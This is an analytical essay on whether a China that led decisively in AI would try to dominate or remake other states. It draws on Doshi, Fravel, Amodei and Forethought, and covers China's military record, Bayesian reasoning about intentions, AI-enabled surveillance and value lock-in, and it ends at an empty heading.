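The list may be more elastic than the study suggests, because a country that trades everywhere can find something to defend almost anywhere. *The Defensive Aggressor* (Chan 2026), by one of the study's co-authors, still holds that China's basic goals have barely changed since 1949, but adds that its tools for pursuing them are expanding and that its search for stability frightens others. The Qing court had no interests in Panama, but when American pressure pushed a Hong Kong company out of two ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of the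 shipping companies that had temporarily taken over.

According to *We want to know what China wants*, in Pearls and Irritations, Doshi's letter accuses the study of cherry-picking evidence and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Minran Liu, who wrote the article, says that people who are sure China wants to dominate Asia count both its military growth and its anger at American deployments as proof. Liu asks Doshi's side what evidence would change their minds.

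### The long game

Doshi's theory predicts when China's behaviour should change. In *The Long Game*, Doshi (2021) argues that China has tried since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide. He compared party documents, speeches and leaders' memoirs with China's military, political and economic actions. He gives most weight to "strategic guidelines", the short phrases that tell officials how to approach foreign policy. In his account, the guideline changes when China's leaders revise their view of how strong or how threatening the United States is.

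Brookings and CFR's *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* describe three phases.

| Guideline | What prompted it | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| "Hide capabilities and bide time", under Deng | Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more dangerous | Quietly blunted American power, particularly in Asia |
| "Actively accomplish something", under Hu from 2009 | The financial crisis made the United States look weaker | Improved its ability to control the sea and land troops, and launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank |
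| "Great changes unseen in a century", under Xi from 2017 | The Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election suggested that the West was declining | Extended its challenge from Asia to the wider world |

*Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (Doshi, 2021) traces the third phrase to 1872, when the Qing general Li Hongzhang complained of "great changes unseen in 3,000 years" as Western powers preyed on China. Xi has adapted Li's lament about weakness to describe an opportunity.

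Deng Xiaoping may never have issued his maxim about keeping a low profile in its famous full form, but in April 1992 he said that China would have to keep a low profile for some years before it became a larger political force, and that its words would then carry a different weight. Chinese scholars often read this as advice to be modest, but it can just as easily be read as advice to wait until China is stronger.

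If Doshi is right, China's restraint in the 1990s reflected a judgement about American strength, and a decisive lead in AI would change that judgement more than the financial crisis did. But his evidence does not rule out that China's aims are modest. A state that wanted only to protect its trade and recover Taiwan would also do more as it grew stronger, and its leaders would announce the change in new slogans.

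Doshi's account of China's final goal is also less extreme than the conquest that some advocates of an AI race fear. He expects that a China that succeeded would be fairly content with a very large sphere of influence, with superior influence in its own region and "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, where it would favour autocratic norms. Friedman (2026), in *How Far Do Beijing's Ambitions Reach?*, expects less. In Friedman's reading, China wants "global preeminence", a position as first among equals that gives it priority without the duties of running the world, and would be fairly content with a tributary order.

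### Bases, budgets and wars

Some opponents of an AI race base their argument on what China has done rather than what it says. They distinguish three dangers that people often conflate when they talk about China winning. China might overthrow or control other governments. It might become so rich and admired that other countries chose to copy its system. Or it might just make its own government safe from foreign overthrow, which is a danger only to those who hope to overthrow it. The opponents think the first danger has little basis in China's record. Their factual claims vary in quality.

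| Claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| China has never attacked a country that did not border it | False for imperial China. A Ming fleet fought in Sri Lanka around 1411 and carried off a local king, and the Mongol emperors sent fleets against Japan and Java. Since 1949 China's wars have all been close to its borders. |
| It has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly | False. Mao's government armed rebels in several countries. |
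| It has one foreign military base, and the United States has over 700 | Roughly right. Djibouti is China's only acknowledged overseas base, but its navy also uses Ream in Cambodia. Counts of American bases run from about 130 to 750, depending on the definition. |
| Its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea | True. |
| It spends 1.7 percent of GDP on its military, half the American share | True, but that is about $300 billion a year, more than any country except the United States. |
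| It gives 0.07 percent of GDP in foreign aid, against 1.2 percent for the United States | The American figure is wrong. Aid was about 1.2 percent of the federal budget, and less than 0.3 percent of GDP. |
| It promises never to use nuclear weapons first | True since 1964, although nobody can verify such a promise. Its stockpile roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025. |
| It has compromised on most of its land borders | True, with India and Bhutan the main exceptions. |

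The claim about borders would be weak evidence even if it were true. A state that cannot carry an army across an ocean can fight only its neighbours, and if it conquers them, it gains new neighbours to fight. How often China has fought when it could is more useful evidence. It fought in Korea from 1950, against India in 1962, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and against Vietnam in 1979. It has not fought a war since, though its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in the Spratly Islands in 1988 and its soldiers killed 20 Indians in a border brawl in 2020. The optimists' best evidence is that China became much less warlike during the decades when its power grew fastest, although those were also the decades when it gained most from peace.

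The Korean War complicates the claim that China leaves foreign governments alone. In 1950 China's army rescued Kim Il Sung's regime when American-led forces had nearly destroyed it, which was a case of regime imposition. Roy believes that Mao feared political pressure from an American ally on the border, even without an invasion. Chinese troops left in 1958, and North Korea has often ignored Beijing's wishes. The People's Republic has never sent its own army to create a communist neighbour, as opposed to saving an existing one.

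*Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, counts 23 Chinese territorial disputes since 1949 and finds that China offered compromises in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half the contested land. Fravel found that China compromised mostly when unrest at home, such as revolts in Tibet or Xinjiang, made it need its neighbours' help. It used force mostly when it thought its hold on a claim was weakening. A dominant China that was also secure at home would have neither reason, so its past settlements and wars are both poor guides to what it would do.

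### America in 1895

A rising power's restraint has misled observers before. In 1895 the United States had the world's largest industrial economy but a regular army of fewer than 30,000 men, so a European could easily have thought it harmless. Three years later it defeated Spain, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and annexed Hawaii. It fought a brutal war to keep the Philippines, and by 1916 its troops had also occupied Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic.

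A careful observer would have been less surprised, because the United States had already shown its ambitions near home. It had taken about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and most of a continent from its native peoples, but had lacked a navy to pursue those ambitions overseas. Judging China the same way would mean giving little weight to its peaceful record in Africa and a great deal to Tibet, the South China Sea and Taiwan.

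American ambitions also did not keep growing with American power. In 1946, when the United States was stronger than it had ever been, it gave the Philippines independence. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. It probably could not have done so at first, since it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, but the case still shows that a temporary lead does not always result in conquest.

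A state's interests can grow because power lets it pursue more aims, and because a richer country has more citizens, loans and shipping abroad to protect. Scobell and He accept that China's overseas interests are "ever-expanding", but think its foreign ambitions are mainly an extension of its domestic ones. They describe China's leaders as fairly confident of their hold on power in the short term but worried about the longer term. In practice, they say, Beijing mostly reacts to what it sees as American attacks.

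The strongest reason to expect a dominant China to behave well is the argument that it acts aggressively mainly when provoked, since a China that had overtaken the United States would have much less to react to. But Beijing decides what counts as provocation. It officially calls its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack", and it has treated Australian newspaper reports as provocations. A government that sees hostile criticism as aggression could keep reacting long after it had no military rivals.

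China's leaders may also come to want different things. *What China Will Want* (Legro, 2007) argued that a great power's intentions depend on its guiding ideas about foreign policy and do not follow automatically from its strength. These ideas tend to last until events discredit them and a replacement is ready. For forty years China's guiding idea was to grow rich by joining the world economy. If China could produce everything it needed with its own AI, its leaders might conclude that this idea had served its purpose, and nobody knows what would replace it.

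### Patient or content

A state that holds back may be content, meaning it would not want to dominate others even if it could, or patient, meaning it wants to dominate them but is waiting until nobody can stop it. China's record since 1979 is good evidence that it is not an impatient aggressor like Nazi Germany, but poor evidence about whether it is content or patient, because both kinds of state do best by behaving well while rivals are strong. Game theorists call this pooling, where different types of player choose the same action, so the action reveals little about the player.

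Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how little:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this conduct if content ÷ chance of this conduct if patient)

Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether China is content or patient. They think a content China would have behaved as it has with probability 0.9, and a patient China with probability 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so their belief that China is content rises from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Now suppose China behaved the same way after its rivals had lost all power to resist, when a patient state would hold back with a probability of perhaps 0.2. The ratio would be 4.5, and the belief would rise to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but the change is small whenever the two probabilities are similar. Another decade of restraint under the same constraints would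 add little evidence, because a patient state would show the same restraint.

The argument applies to every state that has never been dominant, including those most people trust, so it does not show that China is biding its time. Someone who already thought China was content has no reason here to change their mind. The argument also assumes that China's leaders have a settled intention. Liu doubts that they have a secret plan for 2049, and suggests that they may not yet know what kind of power China will become. Xi is also 73, so a successor could make that choice.

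### Where China is already dominant

The most informative evidence should come from places where China already faces little resistance, such as Mongolia. Mongolia is a democracy of about 3.5 million people between China and Russia. It was once part of the Qing empire and sells more than 80 percent of its exports to China. When it let the Dalai Lama visit in November 2016, Beijing postponed talks on a loan and imposed new fees on Mongolian goods at a border crossing. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not invite the Dalai Lama again. Yet Mongolia still holds competitive elections, and Beijing has made no visible effort to end them. China seems to make only a few demands of Mongolia, though Russia's presence on Mongolia's other border also gives it a reason to be careful.

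China's treatment of two other small neighbours has differed sharply. Tajikistan settled its border in 2011 by handing over about 1,000 square kilometres, a small fraction of the 28,000 that China had claimed. In Bhutan, China has built villages and roads on disputed land. Both countries are very weak, so weakness alone does not explain the difference. Roy sees the encroachment partly as punishment for sheltering Tibetan refugees, whereas Tajikistan has helped Beijing against Uyghur activists. If he is right, how a small country treats China's internal enemies may matter more than whether it can defend itself.

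The rest of Asia is now a larger test, because Washington's new focus on the Western Hemisphere has made its commitments elsewhere less certain. Claus Soong, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, argues that China is already taking advantage of this. Parulekar (2026) reports in *China in the Indo-Pacific* that in January China increased its pressure on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines while deepening its ties with other countries in South and South-East Asia. These are long-standing targets of Chinese pressure, as Kang and colleagues would predict. If the pressure keeps growing as American attention moves away, that will support Doshi's argument.

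Either of two developments would be strong evidence that China has wider ambitions and is waiting to pursue them, rather than being content with its current aims. Beijing could revive claims that it has formally settled, such as those to the million square kilometres that Russia took in the nineteenth century. It has not done so even though Russia has depended heavily on China since invading Ukraine in 2022, but Russia's nuclear weapons may be the reason. Beijing could also begin to demand changes in how dependent countries choose their governments, even where no Chinese dissident, territory or investment was involved.

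China could accept limits that would still bind it after it became dominant, such as intrusive inspection of its AI projects or court rulings against its territorial claims. Accepting them would be evidence that it is content with what it has, because a content state would lose little by such limits, while they would seriously hinder one that was waiting for the power to take more. China failed its one major test of this kind in 2016, when it refused to accept an international tribunal's ruling against most of its claims in the South China Sea.

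Good behaviour towards weak neighbours is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. While the United States remains powerful, a patient China could treat Mongolia well because it knows others are watching.

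## How AI changes the reasons to impose or to hold back

China's behavior while it has had rivals is a poor guide to what it would do without them. A forecast can also start from motives. Strong states have had reasons to impose their political systems on others and reasons to hold back, and a decisive lead in AI would remove some of those reasons but not others.

### Capability and motive

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei connects repression at home with domination abroad. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be as cruel as the orders require. Obedient AI would remove that limit. A country could also use its lead in AI against other countries. Amodei thinks that if one country's armed forces alone controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone else would be like mice at war with humans. Together,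 the two dangers could produce a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

The essay lists four tools: drone armies, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Drones could defeat any military and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. After years of talking with their users, AI companions might persuade most of them to adopt any ideology. These tools would also work on foreigners, so a government that had built them to protect itself at home would already have much of what it needed abroad.

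Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would be a reliable defence. He adds that a takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Such a takeover would be harder to distinguish from one country choosing to imitate another. If a hegemon's software persuaded enough Brazilians to vote for a strongman, Brazil could lose its democracy without an invasion, a coup or an ultimatum. Other defences would need comparable AI, and a short lag could be decisive. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

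Amodei worries most about the CCP, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. But he adds that the Chinese people themselves are most likely to suffer from the party's AI. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* uses this point to argue that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country a threat to others. It argues that states should be judged by their aggression, and finds the United States far more dangerous on that basis, citing Vietnam, the governments Washington has overthrown and the wars after September 2001. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about denying China chips, but also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

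The objection succeeds against the inference, because Amodei's essay explains how a dominant autocracy could rule the world but gives little reason to think that it would want to. But the magazine's own test is weaker than it looks. The magazine says China has nothing remotely comparable to the American record, but this overlooks Mao's support for rebels in South-East Asia. Any record of aggression also reflects what a state could get away with at the time. A state that faced almost no consequences might act on a motive that was too weak to affect its behaviour before.

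### Soldiers, clerks and informers

Occupying a country takes many people. A common military rule of thumb calls for about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants to suppress an insurgency. For Brazil, with more than 200 million people, that means over four million, about twice the size of China's armed forces. Casualties also reduce support at home, as they did in the Soviet Union, which lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan. Automated forces would reduce both problems, although somebody would still have to build, power and repair the machines. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build superintelligence might even disarm every other military without bloodshed, though it calls this speculative.

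Empires usually made up for their shortage of people by recruiting locals. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, administered an Indian population of nearly 300 million. Indians supplied the clerks, most of the police and most of the soldiers. This dependence weakened imperial control, since local elites could bargain over how they ruled, and the great revolt of 1857 began among Indian soldiers in British service. Machines that could translate, keep records, patrol streets and collect taxes would take that bargaining power away.

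Watching a population used to need many people too. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers for 16 million inhabitants. An AI system that read everyone's messages would need very few of either, and it would carry out orders that people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the killings went ahead. Human reluctance has therefore been an unreliable protection even without AI.

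AI surveillance would make armed resistance much harder to organise, but conquered people can also resist by working slowly, striking or ignoring orders. This hurts an occupier who wants their labour. It would matter much less to a hegemon whose AI-run machines did the work, but that hegemon would also gain less from ruling the country, which weakens one of the oldest motives for conquest.

### Would a hegemon still need foreigners?

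Dependence on foreign customers, suppliers and scientists has given strong states a reason for restraint. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether AI would end it. Once machines can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output, so growth itself speeds up. In a simplified model without trade, output follows

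Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how fast growth accelerates. The larger economy grows faster, so its lead widens. Take two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01. After 25 years the first is three times as large as the second, and after 40 years it is six times as large. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

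Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow as one larger economy. A country would then need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others. It would also have to replace whatever it bought abroad, and no country can make every part of an advanced chip. In Forethought's example, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

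Copying is the more serious obstacle to dominance of this kind. Suppose American AI taught German workers to build robots in German factories. German engineers could then take the robots apart. To prevent this, the leading country would have to forbid sales that made it richer. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks will become rarer once AI systems have replaced human researchers, because no person will know the secrets.

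A country that led in AI would therefore probably keep needing foreigners until it had enough factories and robots of its own. It would probably stop needing foreign scientists before then, because AI would do the research. China might have enough factories and robots sooner than the United States, since it already does nearly a third of the world's manufacturing. The leading country would still need ore and oil, but it could buy or seize them without caring who governed the places they came from.

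### Fear of foreign ideas

According to the regime-security argument, autocrats fear free countries because their own subjects may want the same freedom. That envy leads to revolution only if discontented people can find one another and organise, and if security forces hesitate to shoot them. AI could prevent all of this even if the envy remained. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If they are right, a ruler in Beijing could let citizens watch Taiwanese elections on television without endangering the regime.

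But foreign ideas also reach the people at the top. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Gorbachev's reforms, had studied in New York and spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador in Canada. Surveillance can catch a disloyal general, but it is much less useful against an heir who sincerely changes his mind after taking power. For this reason, the economist Bryan Caplan sees succession as a weak point of totalitarian rule. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports Caplan's worry that such a regime could last an extremely long time if the world moved towards a single government, or if technology let leaders rule for longer. A reader commenting on a post by Caplan on Econlib (2005) asked who in a world state would know what to compare it with.

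A ruler who cared about the system's survival after his death could therefore want free countries gone even if no popular uprising could threaten him. *Stable totalitarianism* gives a similar reason to expand, which is that a totalitarian regime must dominate a large part of the world before it can be stable. This motive would be strongest in a ruler with a doctrine to pass on, and nearly absent in one who cared only about his own lifetime.

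A ruler's fear may not fall as fast as the danger to him does. A system that reported every critical remark could make a nervous ruler more afraid, because he would learn how many people had only pretended to admire him. Rulers who depended on AI would also have a new reason to fear foreigners, since a foreign laboratory able to subvert that AI would frighten them more than a foreign newspaper would.

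### An illustration of the ruler's choice

A simple calculation shows how these changes interact. Suppose a ruler imposes a political system on another country if

pL + V > C

Here p is the chance that the free foreign state unsettles rule at home, and L is the loss to the ruler if it does. V is the value the ruler places on conformity for its own sake, and C is the cost of control. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units, with L = 100 throughout.

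| Situation | V | pL + V | C | Does the ruler impose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI dominance, p = 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| Before AI dominance, p = 0.02 | 2 | 4 | 10 | No |
| After AI dominance, p = 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | No |
| After AI dominance, p = 0.002 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | Yes |

Before AI dominance, the two rulers behave identically because a ruler would need a V above 8 to act. Afterwards, any V above 0.8 is enough. Fear accounts for most of the motive in the first case (2 out of 2.5) but less than a tenth in the last (0.2 out of 2.2), so the ruler's own preferences decide the outcome.

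Control abroad would be most dangerous if it became easy before the ruler was secure at home. If C fell to 1 while p was still 0.02, fear alone would be worth 2, and even a ruler with no interest in conformity would impose. The reverse order seems more likely, because a government already has police, records and cameras in its own country and would probably secure itself there first.

The model's weakest assumption is that V stays fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a "type shift" problem, in which the people who run a country change and so do the aims of those who stay. It suggests that rivals may expect American preferences to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Any government's preferences could change in the same way. For example, a leader who has never thought about how Peru should govern itself may form an opinion once he has the power to enforce it.

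The result also depends heavily on L. For a ruler who expects overthrow to mean prison or death, L might be 1,000. Even with p at 0.002, fear would be worth 2 and would exceed C by itself. The model also leaves out measures short of imposition. A ban on hostile broadcasts might remove most of the danger for a fraction of C, and a frightened but undogmatic ruler would probably choose that. Finally, p differs between countries and is much higher for Taiwan, a Chinese-speaking democracy, than for Uruguay.

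### The minimum intrusion

A hegemon that wanted to remain dominant could hardly avoid interfering in other states, even if it had no wish to convert anyone. To prevent the rise of a challenger, it would at least have to watch other states' AI projects and weapons and stop the ones that could threaten it. Forethought expects the first project to reach superintelligence to be able to block others by sabotage, persuasion or force.

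Weapons inspection can stay narrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material in more than 180 countries and has no say in their elections, taxes or schools. But those countries agreed to the inspections, and the agency does not belong to one state. Nuclear material is also easier to monitor than AI, because making bomb fuel takes large, unusual plants, while computer chips are everywhere and the same ones can be used to design a medicine or a weapon.

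Better methods would also make dangerous AI easier to hide. Suppose that building a forbidden system takes 100,000 specialised chips, and that better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors who had begun by checking a few enormous data centres would have to search ordinary office buildings and find out who had bought what and who was working for whom.

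Past inspections of defeated states show two ways that monitoring can lead to wider control. First, the inspected state may cheat. Allied officers supervised German disarmament from 1920 to 1927, but in the mid-1920s Germany secretly began training pilots in the Soviet Union. An inspecting power that keeps meeting such evasion may decide that it needs a friendlier government to inspect. Second, equipment used to search for laboratories can also be used to spy on politicians. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which both hid the regime's weapons and protected the regime itself.

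AI would make this temptation stronger, because a system that already scanned a country's messages for signs of weapons work could also search them for insults to the hegemon with almost no extra effort. In the illustration, the minimum intrusion would already account for most of C. The hegemon could instead build inspection tools that revealed only whether a data centre was breaking the rules, but nobody could force it to, so whether inspection spread would again depend on what the ruler wanted to know.

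### Tribute in chips and models

A hegemon could supply other states' AI instead of searching for it. Foreign hospitals, banks and ministries would run on its models, in data centres it could switch off. Forethought considers this prospect in a 2026 plan for middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but are unlikely to lead in it. Forethought expects the United States to lead, imagines that country producing 99 percent of world output, and says that middle powers without access to the best AI would be "supplicants".

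A dominant AI power could rank its customers, much as the emperor ranked his tributaries, and sell the best models only to those in favour. But its customers would be much more dependent on it than the tributaries were on the emperor. Korea could have managed without the Ming calendar, whereas a country that relied on foreign AI to run its power grid and hospitals might not last a month without it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese companies would expose even a country's political system to decisions made elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, told Tom Reed that a dominant power might ask its customers for land, a military base or a resource, and that they could do little about it.

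Countries can try to gain leverage before a leader emerges. Forethought advises them to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, keep any nuclear weapons they have, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cuts them off. Later they might demand "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promises. Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, but Forethought doubts that they could catch up. Chatham House calls aligning with one superpower a bet that it will remain willing and able to provide access. It recommends written agreements and enough domestic expertise to leave the arrangement.

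*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the most passive strategy the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins. For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, as *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* points out, the ally could only hope that the superpower respected its sovereignty.

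China's open-weight models give Beijing less control over their users, but Chatham House notes that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's may still leave a country dependent. The next version comes from the same supplier. If China wanted tribute, it would presumably keep its best models in its own data centres.

A hegemon that supplies AI to other states has an easier alternative to imposing a regime, because it can get compliance from whatever government is in office. It can also set conditions on how that government rules, as Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would do openly. Members would share chips and defend one another, with "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Most people in free countries would welcome that condition, but Beijing could use the same method to require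 its customers to silence Chinese exiles.

Forethought's last safeguard is AI trained to refuse any order to crush other countries. This would bind the leading state only if its government could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean permanently giving up military power to a machine. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to the United States. An autocrat would have another reason to reject it, because the power to override the AI would also protect him from his own army.

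### One ruler or a party leadership

If the decision depends mainly on preferences, it matters how many people's preferences count. In a party leadership that decides collectively, a member with an obsession has to persuade indifferent colleagues who would rather spend the money elsewhere. A single unchecked ruler can act on a grudge, as the Yongle emperor did in Vietnam.

Collective rule does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Politburo debated for months in 1968 and still invaded Czechoslovakia. But a handful of men around an ailing Brezhnev decided to invade Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1981 a warier Politburo chose not to invade Poland. The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that autocracies whose leaders answer to a civilian elite start military conflicts about as rarely as democracies, while personal dictators start more. Weeks attributes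 this to the elite's power to remove a leader who gambles and loses.

That check works only if the leader can lose and the elite can act against him, and AI dominance threatens both conditions. If he cannot be defeated abroad, his colleagues have no failure to punish him for, and if the police and army are machines that obey only him, they have no means of punishing him. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A party could require several leaders to approve major orders, much as missile crews need two officers to launch, but it would have to build that rule into the system before one man controlled it.

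China's position between the two types has shifted. Deng's generation tried to spread power after Mao's death, but Xi had the presidency's two-term limit abolished in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. According to Forethought's note on world government, going from one person in charge to a hundred million represented widens the range of moral views by eight orders of magnitude. The CCP has about a hundred million members, but the seven men on its Politburo Standing Committee hold most of the power, which is an improvement of less than one order of magnitude over rule by one person.

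One ruler is also harder to predict than a committee. He might have little curiosity about the world and leave it alone, and his successor might be a zealot. Suppose each new ruler has a one in ten chance of caring enough about conformity to impose it. Over ten rulers, the chance that at least one would impose it is 65 percent. The successors of the worst tyrants have often been milder, as Khrushchev was after Stalin and Deng after Mao, but both took power in systems where a ruler still needed the cooperation of frightened colleagues.

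A small group that captured a democracy might be more ambitious than a party or an heir, because people who stage coups tend to want power. Forethought thinks such a group could use obedient AI to block the trade that would otherwise let other countries catch up, which a free and divided society would find hard to do. But the group could want to own most of the world's economy without wanting other countries to share a creed. If it had no ideology, it might take resources and territory, and impose a system only where an existing government got in its way.

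## How much the hegemon's values matter for the long-term future

A hegemon with no ideology could leave foreign governments alone and take only what nobody yet owns, which is almost everything in the universe. Philosophers who study the very long-term future therefore worry less about whether other countries keep their constitutions than about whose values will guide humanity for the next million years. They disagree about how much it matters whether those values come from Beijing, Washington or one particular ruler.

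### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future for a very long time and nobody can revise it. *Here Are The Pathways* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom in 2005 and requires the values to last for centuries. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, objects to the word "can". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that rulers might be able to change course but never want to.

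MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), where lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might end up holding shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. Values can still change afterwards, but only within the smaller range. One country's victory could therefore count as lock-in even if its government later changed radically.

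Past rulers could not preserve their values indefinitely, because they died, their heirs had other ideas, and officials reinterpreted their laws. MacAskill describes how a hegemon with advanced AI could avoid all three problems. It would write a constitution, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and build every police and military machine to obey it. It would store copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroyed one, and periodically reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

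A ruler who never died might not need a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. There would then be no succession, which Bryan Caplan saw as a weak point of totalitarian rule.

The usual objection is that nothing in history has lasted, so the effects of any victory would eventually fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that upheaval can end. MacAskill expects this century's events to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

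### Governing Earth and owning the rest

When people argue about how bad a hegemon would be, they often confuse three questions: how people would live under it, whether moral views could still improve, and who would control resources beyond Earth. A hegemon can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. It might make everyone healthy and rich but permanently lock in today's views about animals. Or it might run a harsh police state at home but let other countries settle other stars.

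The question about resources beyond Earth gets the least attention in foreign policy, but it may matter most. Capturing the solar system's resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A country that captured them first could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent material one and outgrow everyone else without military action. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

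A hegemon could decide most of the future without interfering in any other country's internal affairs. Suppose it left every existing government in place and let every election on Earth go ahead, but let nobody else launch a rocket. After some thousands of years, several billion people might live on Earth in about two hundred countries, and trillions might live elsewhere under the hegemon's rules. The hegemon could truthfully say that it had kept the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, because outer space is not part of any country's internal affairs.

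The United States is currently better placed to do this than China. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether Washington could use that lead to lock rivals out of space.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the ore. *How to make the future better* recommends an international understanding that the treaty forbids "seizers keepers". It also recommends temporary agreements, like the interim terms under which Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began. Those terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States, and members started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. A hegemon could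 break any such agreement, but governments can at least sign one now, while no hegemon exists.

### A utilitarian case for an American lead

One argument for preferring an American hegemon concedes a surprising amount to the CCP. It is broadly utilitarian, meaning that it judges outcomes by total welfare, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Dominance in AI might give China control of space as well as Earth, so most of the people it would rule have not been born yet.
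2. The party's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is terrible, but minorities would be a tiny part of such a population, which would be mostly Han Chinese in culture.
3. The party represses people because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow it, it could tolerate critics and stop only violent rebels, perhaps with miniature drones.
4. Central planning has led to disasters such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Superintelligent planners would probably avoid mistakes on that scale.
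5. Average welfare under the party might therefore be fairly high.
6. But the best possible futures probably look very different from the present, and people would have to make moral discoveries to reach them. Liberal societies are better at this because they take strange new ideas seriously.
7. A handful of CCP leaders would not allow that kind of discovery, so the future would be pleasant but would lose most of the value it could have had.

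Many readers will find the second premise repellent. Minorities would be so few partly because the party had assimilated them or left them out of its settlements in space. Anyone who values diversity or human rights for their own sake will think this future is much worse than the argument implies.

The third premise is the least secure. Entrenched autocracies have rarely relaxed just because they felt safe. Taiwan and South Korea began to democratise in the late 1980s, but their rulers faced growing opposition at home and depended on American protection. The CCP loosened its grip after Mao's death, when the country was poor and the party badly needed growth. A dominant China would have none of these reasons to relax. Even if it did, the freedom to criticise rulers may be worth little when nobody can remove them.

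Forethought gives a different reason to expect less surveillance, though not a comforting one. After a transition to advanced AI, most beings would probably be AIs, and rulers could choose those AIs' preferences. With enough technology, rulers could choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator who knew that nobody would ever wish to rebel would have no disagreement to repress and no need to watch anyone.

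The sixth premise has some support from Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that party rule, rather than Chinese culture, is the obstacle to moral change. A popular statistic puts charitable giving at 0.03 percent of GDP in China, the lowest of 24 countries, and at 1.44 percent in the United States, but this is weaker evidence because the two countries have very different customs and tax systems.

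The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an American-led future would stay pluralistic. In the United States as in China, the most efficient economy could be one in which copies of a single AI, all with the same values, did nearly all the work. Western groups might also break away into space colonies with their own rules, some of them appalling, and nobody would be able to stop them.

### A narrow target

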